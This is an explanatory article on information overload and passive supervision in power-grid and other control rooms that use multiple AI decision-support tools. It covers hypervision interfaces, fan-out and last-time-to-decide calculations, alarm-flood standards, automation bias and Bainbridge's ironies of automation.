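# Hypervision, information overload and passive supervision in control rooms that use many AI tools

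## What do control-room operators do, and what is hypervision?

In a control room, a small team monitors and controls infrastructure too large to see at once, such as a power grid, a railway network, a region of airspace or a chemical plant. Operators work with screens, alarms and telephones, and increasingly with artificial intelligence (AI) tools that forecast problems and recommend responses. Hypervision is a proposed interface that gathers the output of many applications and presents it as prioritised tasks with context, in place of separate screens and alarms. Engineers at Réseau de Transport d'Électricité (RTE), which runs the French high-voltage grid, proposed it to reduce information overload. It is also relevant to another risk, that operators who receive ready-made answers all day end up approving them without working on the problem.

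### The operator's job

A transmission system operator, or grid company, runs the high-voltage lines that carry power from large generators to cities and regional networks. In its control room, operators watch how much power each line and transformer carries, whether voltages stay within limits, and whether generation matches demand. They also track which lines are out of service for repair and how the weather will affect wind and solar output. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a design thesis based on observation at the Dutch grid company TenneT, Koster (2025) reports that planned maintenance often dominates the day, nights are quieter, and a single intervention that needs outside parties can last for hours and disrupt everything else.

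The operators are highly trained engineers. Their job requires studies, planning and adaptable decisions far more than repeating set responses, and they can need months to learn an unfamiliar system (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020, *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*).

The problem operators face most often is congestion, which means that a power line or transformer is loaded beyond its safe limit, or would be after a likely failure. A line that carries too much current heats up and expands, and automatic protection eventually disconnects it. Its load then shifts to other lines, which may also overload, and a chain of such failures can cause a blackout.

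The words "after a likely failure" come from the N-1 rule, under which the grid must survive the loss of any one element. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and are each carrying 60, neither is overloaded. But if one failed, the other would have to carry 120, so the pair already breaks the rule. Operators therefore check both the grid as it is and the grid as it would be after each single failure. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, count a breach in either case as congestion.

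A remedial action is a step that relieves congestion. The usual first choice is switching, which means opening or closing a connection inside a substation. Current divides among the available paths according to how much each path resists it, so switching can steer power away from a congested line. If that isn't enough, the operator can use redispatch, which changes the output of particular generators. Redispatch costs money and takes time because producers must be compensated and someone has to negotiate with them. Operators can also draw on batteries or cut consumption by a few percent. In a critical situation, they may even run part of the grid without its usual backup for a while and watch it closely. They mostly search for a remedial action by hand, picking a candidate from experience and testing it in a simulator.

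Every action also has a last time to decide, the latest moment at which it can start and still take effect before the deadline. Marot and colleagues give an example in which an operator sees two forecast problems at 7:00. One could strike the first area around 9:00, and three corrective actions would be available. The other could strike the second area around 8:30, where only one preventive action would help, and that action takes so long to work that the operator has only a couple of minutes to decide whether to start it. The forecast for the second area may be wrong, but if the operator waits to find out, it will be too late to act. In the first area, waiting can be useful because a new simulation at 8:00 may show that the problem has disappeared.

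Grid companies divide such decisions by time horizon, or how far ahead they look. Day-ahead planners pass on expected trends and possible actions, intraday work relies on forecasts for the next few hours, and real-time work deals with what is happening now. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud as they worked. It concludes that uncertainty falls as time pressure rises across these horizons. Its scheme, which is partly a proposal for future tools, gives each horizon its own kind of decision.

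| Time horizon | Forecast uncertainty | Time to think | What the operator needs to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead | High | Ample | Which congestion patterns could arise, and which plans might suit each; too early to commit |
| Intraday | Medium | Some | A set of staggered plans that trade cost against risk |
| Real time | Low | Very little | One plan that restores a safe state |

Railway dispatchers work under the same time pressure, often responding to delays and defects within minutes by changing a train's speed, path or platform. A local change can likewise affect the whole timetable. One difference matters for AI. Signalling works independently of rescheduling, as Mussi and colleagues point out, so a poor rescheduling decision cannot create a safety-critical situation. In air traffic control, supervisors split or merge sectors of airspace an hour or two ahead, or within minutes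 when something unexpected happens. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) name controllers' ability to monitor traffic as the main limit on airspace capacity. An operator in a process plant watches a manufacturing process and its digital control system rather than a nationwide network. In *Man-machine supervision*, Montmain (2005) describes this job as constant monitoring, with diagnosis and intervention when something malfunctions, and regards many of its tasks as too dependent on context to automate easily.

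### Overload, awareness and passivity

Information overload occurs when more information arrives, relevant or not, than a person can sort and use in the time available. It differs from mental workload, which is the share of a person's mental capacity that current tasks take up. For example, one hard switching problem can take up all of an operator's mental capacity even when the alarm list is empty.

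Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024), a thesis on grid computation, separates grid operators' awareness of the present state from their awareness of future behaviour. It links the first to estimation and the second to simulation. An operator can have the first without the second, for example by knowing the power flow on every line now but missing what the evening wind forecast implies.

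In passive supervision, the operator watches or approves automated decisions without forming an independent view of the situation. Mussi and colleagues summarise the human-factors case against giving people this role, which is that vigilance drops quickly, fatigue rises, and skills fade from disuse. Passive operators also tend to take over more slowly and less well when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

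Overload can lead to passivity, even though overload comes from having too much to handle and passivity from having too little to do. An operator with forty unread alarms, for example, has a good reason to accept a plausible recommendation without checking it.

Three measures recur in studies of these states:

- NASA-TLX, the NASA Task Load Index, is a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was.
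- SART, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, is a questionnaire on which people rate their own awareness.
- SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, puts questions to people while they work and times their answers.

The two questionnaires record opinions. Someone who missed an event may still give a high rating on SART, because they cannot report what they did not notice.

### From more screens to hypervision

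In the mid-twentieth century, grid operators did nearly everything by hand, including setting generator output, forecasting demand and reconnecting lines after faults. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) describes how automation has since taken over much of that work, while the number of tasks has kept growing. Weather-dependent generation made flows harder to predict, new lines became harder to build, and operators had to coordinate with more markets and neighbouring grids. Control rooms added another application, and often another screen, for each new need. Upgrades to protection equipment typically also brought a large increase in alarms, many of them unnecessary.

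In *Control Room of the Future*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) fitted eye-tracking glasses to two participants during training at the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the power system of the country's eastern and southern states. Each desk has seven screens. The training scenarios involved 28 applications, of which operators used ten to twelve heavily. In a two-and-a-half-minute investigation of a tripped line, a specialist with five years' experience used ten windows across four applications and switched between them fourteen times. Two people in a training room are too few to establish an average, but the example illustrates what linking information by hand involves.

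The RTE team had described the same condition in 2020. In conventional supervision, operators watch many separate applications and alarm lists, and must link and rank the information themselves. Marot and colleagues judged this manageable for up to about ten applications and impractical beyond that. They cite no experiment for the number, so it is best read as practitioners' experience. They also expected operators to have to consider 100 to 1,000 times as much data.

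They proposed that operators work from a list of tasks while the separate applications run in the background. Suppose a line will probably overload at two in the afternoon because a neighbouring line is out for repair. Under conventional supervision, the forecast is in one window, the repair schedule is in another, and the operator has to keep the possible switching actions in mind. Under hypervision, the operator would see a single task showing the expected overload, its probable cause, the time left and some candidate actions. Tasks can concern the coming hours as well as the present minute, and operators can create their own tasks and change the order of priority. The 2022 paper, written with colleagues from TenneT, Delft University of Technology and the Electric Power Research Institute, extended the idea into a design for the whole control centre.

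RTE summarizes the aim as "the right information at the right time to the right person". Drawing on older work in cognitive engineering, Koster objects that no system can always determine what is right, and that this often becomes clear only in hindsight. He would therefore keep all the underlying data available to the operator. He also thinks the full vision is well ahead of current practice, although parts of it exist as software. LF Energy's *FOSDEM Energy Devroom* (2025) describes a demonstration by RTE's Frédéric Didier of OperatorFabric, an open-source tool for decision-making and collaboration in energy control rooms.

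### Hypervision as an interface and as a role

In their 2022 paper, Marot and colleagues propose a hypervision interface and also use the idea to describe a job. They write that operators will become "hypervisors" of cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment tied closely to computer control. Automation handles most real-time control, while the operator plans the hours ahead and steps in when the automation fails or events depart from the plan. They compare this with airline pilots, who once steered continuously and now plan a route for the autopilot to follow.

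The hypervision interface is meant to remedy information overload, but the operator's role within it carries a risk of passivity. If events follow the plan, the authors say, the operator can go on planning without worrying about real time. That frees attention but also removes a daily reason to look closely at the grid. The authors ask how far operators will remain in the loop, and they warn that the job could slide into "mere verification" of recommendations, which they liken to the work of airport security scanner operators. The risk depends largely on who does the planning. A hypervisor who weighs forecasts and builds the plan has a demanding job and knows why the plan looks as it does. If software drafts the plan as well, the hypervisor may have little left to do except approve it.

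Hypervision is therefore not an established name for a disorder, although Leyli-abadi and colleagues write of "the issues of information overload and hypervision". They use the phrase when discussing how a standalone tool should join the other tools and time horizons in a control room, and the same paper presents hypervision as the unified interface for that purpose. The harmful state is called passive supervision, and it can arise with or without a hypervision interface. The word has an even looser meaning in industrial software. Codra, a vendor in that field, notes that the meaning varies with the application, from overseeing scattered sites to merging several local control systems, and that centralised information is the common element.

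### What the AI is allowed to do

An operator's role also depends on how much the AI may do without a person. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three modes.

In the first, the AI assists by collecting and combining information, and it may suggest what to do, while the human carries out every action. GridOptions, a decision support tool in use at TenneT, works this way. It offers operators several plans for managing congestion up to 24 hours ahead, with evidence for and against each. Koster and colleagues observe that information still flows only from the tool to the operator.

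In the second mode, the operator and the AI work together. Either can observe, decide and act, so each has to track what the other is doing. Koster and colleagues imagine an operator who likes part of a proposed plan, fixes the configuration of one substation and asks the AI to optimise the rest around that choice. Such exchanges are still mostly confined to design studies, and Mussi and colleagues found few real-world examples.

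In the third mode, the AI acts under supervision. The operator combines automatic functions to complete a task and normally does not adjust how they work internally, but must be able to return to finer manual control when something fails. Railway companies are exploring a version in which software detects a disruption, chooses a new schedule and implements it, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the delay thresholds. The RTE team rejected full autonomy for the grid as a whole in 2020, arguing that only people can currently provide the coordination, responsibility and accountability that such a critical system needs.

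These modes determine who may act, but not who does the thinking. An operator in the first mode can carry out every switching step personally after accepting the top recommendation at a glance. Conversely, Mussi and colleagues argue that a person who directs several AI agents by setting their goals and giving them instructions can stay engaged even though the agents handle most of the subtasks.

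## How does each added AI tool and planning horizon add to an operator's load?

Most AI tools that energy companies have piloted or deployed so far forecast quantities such as electricity demand or prices, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) also lists software that ranks maintenance work. TenneT's operators have GridOptions for congestion.

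Tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are at an earlier stage. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, has a pilot with the software company OATI. CAISO's *2025 year in review* explains that they are testing whether language models can help manage requests to take equipment out of service for planned maintenance. The system, Genie, consists of several AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a series of steps) and can also make real-time recommendations to operators. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, presents eGridGPT, an assistant that combines a language model with grid simulation. More such tools are likely, since the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to support grid operators in real time, as Larson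 (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

| AI function | Time horizon | What the operator receives | Status in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and price forecasting | Intraday and day-ahead | Expected values, which change with each new run | In use at utilities |
| Maintenance prioritisation | Days or longer | A ranking of jobs | In use at some utilities |
| Congestion advice (GridOptions) | Up to 24 hours ahead | Several plans, with evidence for and against each | In use at TenneT |
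| Outage planning (Genie) | Ahead of planned maintenance | Analyses and recommendations on requests | Pilot at CAISO |
| Outage studies (eGridGPT) | Ahead of an outage | Results from as many as 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes | Research project at NLR |
| Alarm triage (eGridGPT) | Real time | A digest of up to 1,000 alarms an hour | Research project at NLR |
| Language-model assistant (eGridGPT, Genie) | Real time and ahead | Answers and recommendations in text | Research project and pilot |

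The table draws on several organisations, and no control room is known to have all seven functions. It is also hard to tell which tools are in use and which are on trial. OATI convened a panel of practitioners at an engineering conference in Montreal in 2026 and made its central question what is "actually running in a control room today", according to OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Still, a grid company that adopted only the forecasting, maintenance and congestion tools would add three streams of results to the applications its operators already watch.

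### What one more result asks of an operator

Suppose that at 10 a.m. a congestion tool recommends a switching action for a line that will probably overload at 2 p.m. The operator first has to understand and judge the recommendation. Faster software does not shorten this step and can make it more frequent. If a tool runs 1,000 outage scenarios in half an hour and only 2% are worth reviewing, the operator has 20 results to read in that time.

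Next, the recommendation may conflict with another tool's output. The congestion tool may have treated a neighbouring line as in service, while the outage-planning tool has just recommended taking that line out for repair. To settle the conflict, the operator needs to find out which inputs differed. That may be impossible. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. An operator who can't find the difference has to run a separate study by hand.

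A sound plan may also become wrong within an hour. Marot and colleagues describe an intraday process at RTE that uses forecasts in five-minute steps over the next few hours and requires many manual entries and simulations. A three-hour forecast at that resolution has 36 steps, and a new run can change any of them. Existing tools mostly solve for a single moment, so operators have to work out for themselves how an action will affect the grid three hours later.

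People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so simultaneous problems form a queue. If another task interrupts work on the two o'clock overload, the operator who returns to it has to remember how far the work had got and check what has changed since. Someone also has to remember the deadline for each postponed task.

A longer planning horizon adds to the operator's load because the same event comes up more than once. An overload expected at two o'clock tomorrow may appear tonight in a day-ahead study, tomorrow morning in an intraday plan and at half past one in a real-time warning. Each time it reappears, the operator has to compare the new information with the old. In the planning role that Marot and colleagues foresee, operators still step in when automation fails, so they take on planning in addition to emergency duty. But an overload that planners resolve the evening before never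 becomes an emergency, and the RTE team argues that better planning tools could help a control room anticipate busy periods and share the work more evenly.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical control room with six AI tools, each tool gives two results an hour, and the operator needs three minutes to read and judge each result. Reading and judging them takes 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 minutes of every hour. With ten tools, it would take the whole hour.

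As tools are added, the number of possible conflicts between their results grows faster than the amount the operator has to read. Among *n* tools, at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could give conflicting results, or 15 pairs for six tools and 45 for ten. The actual number may be lower because some tools, such as a price forecast and a ranking of maintenance jobs, may address unrelated questions. If one pair in ten conflicted in a given hour and each conflict took four minutes to resolve, the operator would spend 6 minutes of that hour resolving conflicts with six tools and 18 minutes with ten.

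| Tools | Reading (minutes per hour) | Possible pairs | Resolving conflicts (minutes per hour) | Total (minutes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 15 | 6 | 42 |
| 7 | 42 | 21 | 8.4 | 50.4 |
| 8 | 48 | 28 | 11.2 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 45 | 18 | 78 |

Eight tools now fill the operator's hour, but performance probably starts to suffer earlier. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies that found people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. This operator reaches that level, 42 minutes of each hour, with six tools.

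The operator also has to recheck open plans when forecasts refresh. If three plans are open, forecasts refresh every 15 minutes and each check takes a minute, rechecking adds 12 minutes of work an hour. This brings the total for the operator with six tools to 54 minutes an hour, not counting phone calls or switching actions.

The example so far leaves out the work that the tools save. Suppose that each tool saves the operator eight minutes of manual study an hour but takes six minutes to read, a net saving of two minutes. With the same rate of conflicts, and ignoring rechecking, five tools save six minutes an hour in total. A sixth adds nothing, because its conflicts with the other five take up the two minutes it saves. Eleven tools save nothing overall, and twelve leave the operator worse off than having none. A company that tested each of the twelve separately would have found every one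 useful.

Averages also understate the operator's load at the busiest times. Tools that monitor the same grid tend to be triggered by the same storm, so their results arrive together. If six results arrive at once, the operator takes fifteen minutes to reach the last one.

### Fan-out: a formula from robotics

Researchers who study how one person can supervise several robots use the term fan-out for the number that person can manage. The original formula has two inputs. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time, during which a robot needs help and does not get it:

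number manageable = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a robot can run for twenty minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, one person can manage 20/4 + 1 = 6 robots, provided no robot has to wait. If each robot also waits four minutes on average, one person can manage only three, since 20/8 + 1 = 3.5.

Robots wait mainly because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that this one needs help. Cummings and Mitchell studied both causes in a simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a military mission, replanning routes and authorising weapons. When they included waiting, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems accounted for most of the delay. In a highly automated version, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, queues should have been short, but unnoticed problems still cut the predicted capacity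 by 36%. More automation can therefore shorten queues without ensuring that the operator notices problems in time.

For an AI tool in a control room, neglect time would be how long the operator can safely leave its last result alone, and interaction time would be how long a new result takes to handle. Cummings and Mitchell stress that the formula gives an upper limit. In the case without waiting, the person with six robots is busy for the whole of each 24-minute cycle. To be busy less than 70% of the time, the same person could manage only four.

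Even this limit may be too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run unattended from how long its operator thinks it can. In the paper's study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. According to the paper's own model, the shortfall grows with the error in the operator's estimate. Similarly, if a wind forecast is reliable for one hour, a grid operator who trusts it for two will check it too late, and one who trusts it for only ten minutes will waste time on needless checks.

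The formula also assumes that the robots are alike and independent, whereas tasks on a power grid differ and affect one another. Marot and colleagues point out that voltage control can depend on the condition of equipment, the stability of the system, the handling of failures and the behaviour of generators. When an operator relieves one line by switching, the current moves to other lines, so finishing one task can mean checking several others sooner. If that halves the neglect time in the example from twenty minutes to ten, the manageable number drops from 3.5 to 10/8 + 1 = 2.25. The formula is still useful for showing which quantities matter, but it is not a sound basis for deciding how many tools a grid operator can handle.

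### Last time to decide

A robot that waits for help usually performs worse for a while. A grid operator who waits too long can lose an option altogether. Mussi and colleagues calculate the last time to decide by subtracting an action's lead time from the deadline:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time

The deadline for responding to an overload alarm is the moment when automatic protection disconnects the line. If that will happen in twenty minutes and an action takes fifteen to have an effect, the operator has five minutes to choose it. Switching takes effect quickly, but starting a power station can take hours.

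In the RTE team's two-area scenario, the operator who starts at 7:00 has only a couple of minutes to begin the preventive action in the second area, which implies a lead time of about 88 minutes. Marot and colleagues give no figures for the three corrective actions in the first area, so the lead times for A, B and C below are invented.

| Area | Forecast incident | Action | Lead time | Last time to decide |
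|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 8:30 | The only preventive action | 88 minutes | 7:02 |
| First | 9:00 | A | 50 minutes | 8:10 |
| First | 9:00 | B | 25 minutes | 8:35 |
| First | 9:00 | C | 10 minutes | 8:50 |

The 8:00 simulation comes before all three deadlines in the first area but an hour too late for the second area, where the operator has to decide using the 7:00 forecast.

That decision depends on how likely the incident is and how much harm it would do. If the preventive action costs €20,000, always works and would avert €200,000 of damage, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the incident exceeds 10%. That probability is harder to get than the other figures. Mussi and colleagues report that it usually comes from statistical studies of past events or from a forecasting model. The operator has two minutes to judge whether it fits that morning's conditions. If the operator is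 busy at 7:00 with another result that takes three minutes to review, the chance to act passes before anyone has looked at this one.

The deadlines can also move. Suppose the 8:00 simulation shows the first-area incident arriving at 8:40 instead of 9:00. The last times to decide become 7:50 for A, 8:15 for B and 8:30 for C. The operator had ten more minutes to choose A under the old forecast, but under the new one that deadline passed ten minutes ago. An operator who had planned around A now has to start again with less time.

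The two areas are also connected. Marot and colleagues ask whether the preventive action in the second area would make the first less secure, and whether someone has scheduled an outage there that the simulation does not yet include. To find out, the operator would have to simulate the first area again, with little time before the 7:02 deadline. The scenario has only two forecast problems and four actions. The RTE team offers no solution and uses it to show that even a morning that looks simple requires hard trade-offs.

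### Alarm floods

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with a related form of overload for decades, and their engineers have quantified it. The best-known guidance is EEMUA 191, which a British-based association of equipment users first published in 1999. The fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems*, came out in November 2024. The other main document is ISA-18.2, an American standard published in 2009 and revised in 2016.

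An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to the automation company ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends a long-term average of less than one alarm in ten minutes during normal running, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives slightly looser typical targets of one or two alarms in ten minutes, with floods taking up less than 1% of the time.

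Control rooms can exceed these limits by a wide margin. NLR cites handling 1,000 alarms an hour as a use for eGridGPT. That rate is about 167 alarms in ten minutes, almost seventeen times the flood threshold. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, reported that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before an explosion there in 1994, or 25 a minute. *Seeing the woods for the trees* (Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples, 2017) names poor alarm handling as a contributory factor in both that accident and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Both accidents had several causes, so they cannot show how much harm the alarms did by themselves.

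Alarm limits do not transfer directly to AI tools. An alarm reports a problem that needs action, often in a single line, whereas a recommendation may contain several plans to compare. If each recommendation took three minutes to read, ten arriving in ten minutes would require half an hour of reading. The limits also apply only to what a company counts as an alarm. A control room could meet every target in EEMUA 191 and still overload its operators with forecasts, warnings and advice in other windows.

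### Why filtering is not enough

In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) explain why showing operators less data often fails to relieve overload. They reviewed experience with space mission control, highly automated cockpits, nuclear control rooms and operating theatres, and identified three ways designers had understood the problem.

Woods and colleagues think that working out which data matter is a deeper difficulty than cluttered screens or too much work for the time available, which some designers addressed by removing data or automating part of the work. Which data matter depends on the situation. Before the Apollo 11 moon landing, for example, flight controllers wrote rules for the spacecraft's computer alarms. They could ignore some alarms that occurred once while other readings were normal, but the same alarm could be grounds for abandoning the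 landing if it kept returning and other readings were bad. A filter based only on the alarm code could not have distinguished the two cases. Woods and colleagues also cite a nuclear accident scenario that is hard for operators because the decisive reading is one that usually doesn't matter.

In the settings reviewed, new automated aids often created extra work when people were already busiest, and became one more source competing for their attention. Operators had to ask what the machine was doing, why, and what it would do next. This evidence is old, and the automation in those cockpits could not explain itself in plain language the way a language-model assistant can. But an operator needs explanations most during an emergency, when there is the least time to read them.

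More recent guidance applies the same concern to groups of AI tools. IMPETUS, a project that developed such tools for security operations centres, acknowledges that they will increase the quality, relevance and volume of information, which may overwhelm the operator. As a precaution, the project's *Potential Operator Overloads* advises organisations to assess how many tools each person has to use, but it gives no maximum.

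### An experiment with railway alarms

Dadashi and colleagues tested whether additional information slows people down. They briefly trained 31 students with no experience of alarm systems, who then handled simulated wind alarms on a railway. In the first task, the students compared a gust speed with a threshold and accepted or cancelled the alarm. In the second, they cleared the alarm by choosing a speed limit for the type of train affected. Between alarms, they searched a log for equipment faults so the researchers could measure their spare mental capacity.

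Each participant saw one of three levels of information. The first level included only what the task required. The second added context, such as wind alarms elsewhere and warnings of ice, and the third was meant to help people predict future alarms.

Participants took longer to clear alarms at each higher level, and the differences were statistically significant. Times to accept alarms also rose, but those differences could have been due to chance. The number of errors in clearing alarms varied significantly between levels, although the paper is inconsistent about which level was worst. Performance on the fault log did not differ significantly.

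The participants' comments help explain the delay. Everyone at the second level looked at the optional location information, and one said, "there is an option there and you just want to use it". At the third level, one participant said of the information about future alarms, "I felt it was too much". Yet five of the eleven people at that level did use some of the additional data, wind speeds from a neighbouring station, to anticipate alarms while accepting or cancelling them.

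The result fits the idea that more information slows people down, particularly when they have to choose an action rather than just recognise a problem. But the groups had only ten or eleven members each, and experienced operators may be better at ignoring what they don't need. Some of the delay may also reflect better work, because a participant who noticed ice had to find a different speed limit. The paper lists the same items for the second and third levels of the clearing task, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference between them. The experiment varied the information within one display and did not include AI advice, so it doesn't show what happens when an operator has to reconcile several tools.

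### Is ten applications a real limit?

In 2022, Marot and colleagues repeated the RTE team's estimate of about ten applications in almost the same words, again without an experiment or citation to support it. None of the studies discussed above tests the estimate, because none gave operators the same events to handle with different numbers of applications.

Some other findings come close to ten, but they measure different things. Goodwin and colleagues saw Australian operators make heavy use of ten to twelve applications in training. This shows that people work with about that many, but not whether a thirteenth would cause trouble. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled between one and twelve aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft could do without help. A range that wide suggests the kind of work matters more than the number of things to supervise. The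 threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes is a rate and is unrelated to the number of applications.

The worked example also reached sixty minutes at ten tools, but only because of the numbers chosen for it. An operator could check twenty tools in the hour if each result took a minute and a half to read, but only five if each took six minutes.

Woods and colleagues go further and call questions about people's maximum rate of processing data meaningless. People faced with more data find new ways to picture the problem, divide the work differently and develop new skills. That is a good argument against a universal maximum rate, but even highly skilled operators need minutes to judge some results, and some actions are possible only until a set time, such as 7:02.

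A count of ten applications is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to buy an eleventh. The number of results per hour, the time each one takes, how often they conflict and how soon they expire would be more informative. A single tool that issues a result every five minutes takes as much reading time as all six tools in the worked example.

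## Why do operators become passive supervisors?

Operators can become passive because they have too much to do or too little. An operator who has more results than time to read them will accept some without checking. An operator who has had nothing to do for hours also stops looking closely. Automating more tasks helps the overloaded operator but can make the idle one more passive by leaving even less to do.

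### Too little to do

When software keeps a region free of congestion through a quiet night and the operator only has to watch it, the first thing to fade is the operator's vigilance. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites laboratory research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people could keep up effective attention to a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

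Operators also become less aware of the grid. In the slides *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley attributes this loss to poor monitoring and misplaced trust, to changes in the feedback people receive, and to a shift from active to passive processing. An operator who chooses a switching action has to work out where the current will go and tends to remember the answer. When software makes the choice, the operator may see the same numbers without doing that reasoning.

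Automation changes the feedback operators receive because it can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, automatic voltage control might offset a slow decline in voltage for hours, so the voltage looks normal until the equipment cannot correct any further.

Skill takes longer to fade, over months or years without practice. An operator may recover from one dull night with a coffee and a careful look at the screens, but that would probably not restore skills lost over five years of dull nights.

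### Too much to do

Accepting a recommendation is the easiest response for a busy operator. Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time and checking a recommendation takes six minutes. An operator who checked every one would spend five hours, on average, for each error found. If the vendor raised the tool's accuracy to 99.5%, finding each error would take twenty hours. Almost every check would seem like wasted time, and the operator could almost always skip one without consequence. Checking might still be worthwhile if a single error could cause a blackout, but the operator would see little evidence of that in daily work.

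Endsley calls the wider problem the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over.

Researchers call the resulting behaviour complacency when operators monitor automation less closely than its reliability justifies, and automation bias when they let a machine's advice replace their own search for information. Automation bias can lead to an error of omission, such as missing an overload because the tool gave no warning, or an error of commission, such as carrying out a bad switching plan because the tool recommended it.

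Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, so it affects busy people as much as lazy ones. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

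Marot and colleagues also cite anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received. If operators see the recommended plan before they look at the grid, whatever they see afterwards may seem to fit the plan.

Some older evidence points the other way. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko, which reported that people let a computer assign most tasks when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which computer advice made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A US Air Force report, based on about four decades of experience and research, likewise lists extra workload and slower decisions among the drawbacks of automation.

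Overload can therefore lead operators either to ignore a tool or to obey it. Their response probably depends on whether they trust the tool and whether they could do the job without it. An operator can assign a few tasks by hand but cannot rerun 1,000 outage scenarios, so operators may be more likely to obey current AI tools than they were to obey the systems of 1972.

### How one shift can include both

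The following hypothetical night shift lasts eight hours.

| Time | Situation | Work required, as a share of the time available |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00–03:00 | Quiet; automation handles routine switching | 20% |
| 03:00–05:00 | The wind forecast changes and a few recommendations arrive | 50% |
| 05:00–06:00 | A storm disconnects a line and every tool reports at once | 110% |

The average workload is about 39%, well below the 70% at which performance tends to suffer. But the operator has little reason to look closely at the grid for five hours and then faces 66 minutes of work in a single hour. The quiet period also makes the busy hour harder, because the operator may have lost track of the grid. If each task then takes a quarter longer, the 66 minutes become more than 80, and accepting recommendations unread becomes even more tempting.

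Accidents can also fit both explanations. Poor alarm handling contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, which some writers also describe as an out-of-the-loop failure.

Supervision is not always light work. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings from earlier studies of partly automated cars, where the driver must watch the road while the car steers. Some found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. A workload score alone does not show whether someone is still following events.

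### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. She argues that designers who see operators as unreliable try to remove them, but can automate only what they know how to specify. Operators keep the remaining tasks, and also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal running, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintained that skill. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

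The argument depends on several claims, and they are not equally secure.

**Unused skills fade.** Bainbridge applies this to both manual skills, such as bringing a process smoothly to a new level, and cognitive skills, such as diagnosing a fault. She cites studies showing that experienced operators change a process's level in fewer steps than novices, who tend to overshoot. Those studies show how much skill matters, but they did not follow operators as automation took over their work. Grid operators rarely steer anything continuously, so the loss of cognitive skills matters more for them. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by acting and seeing the result. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have the same skills.

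**Operators need time to build a picture of the process.** In manual plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge describes this picture as a set of predictions and decisions that would be useful later, rather than a memory of raw readings. The same applies to power grids. In the earlier overload alarm example, the operator had five minutes to choose an action, so someone who needed 15 minutes to understand the situation would miss the deadline.

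**People are poor at watching for rare events.** The 1950 research used displays on which almost nothing happened. A control room with hundreds of alarms an hour is very different, so the half-hour limit on attention is most relevant to quiet nights. It may also apply to one reliable system in a busy room that nobody watches because it never fails. Bainbridge suggests automatic alarms for rare faults, but then asks who will notice when the alarm system stops working.

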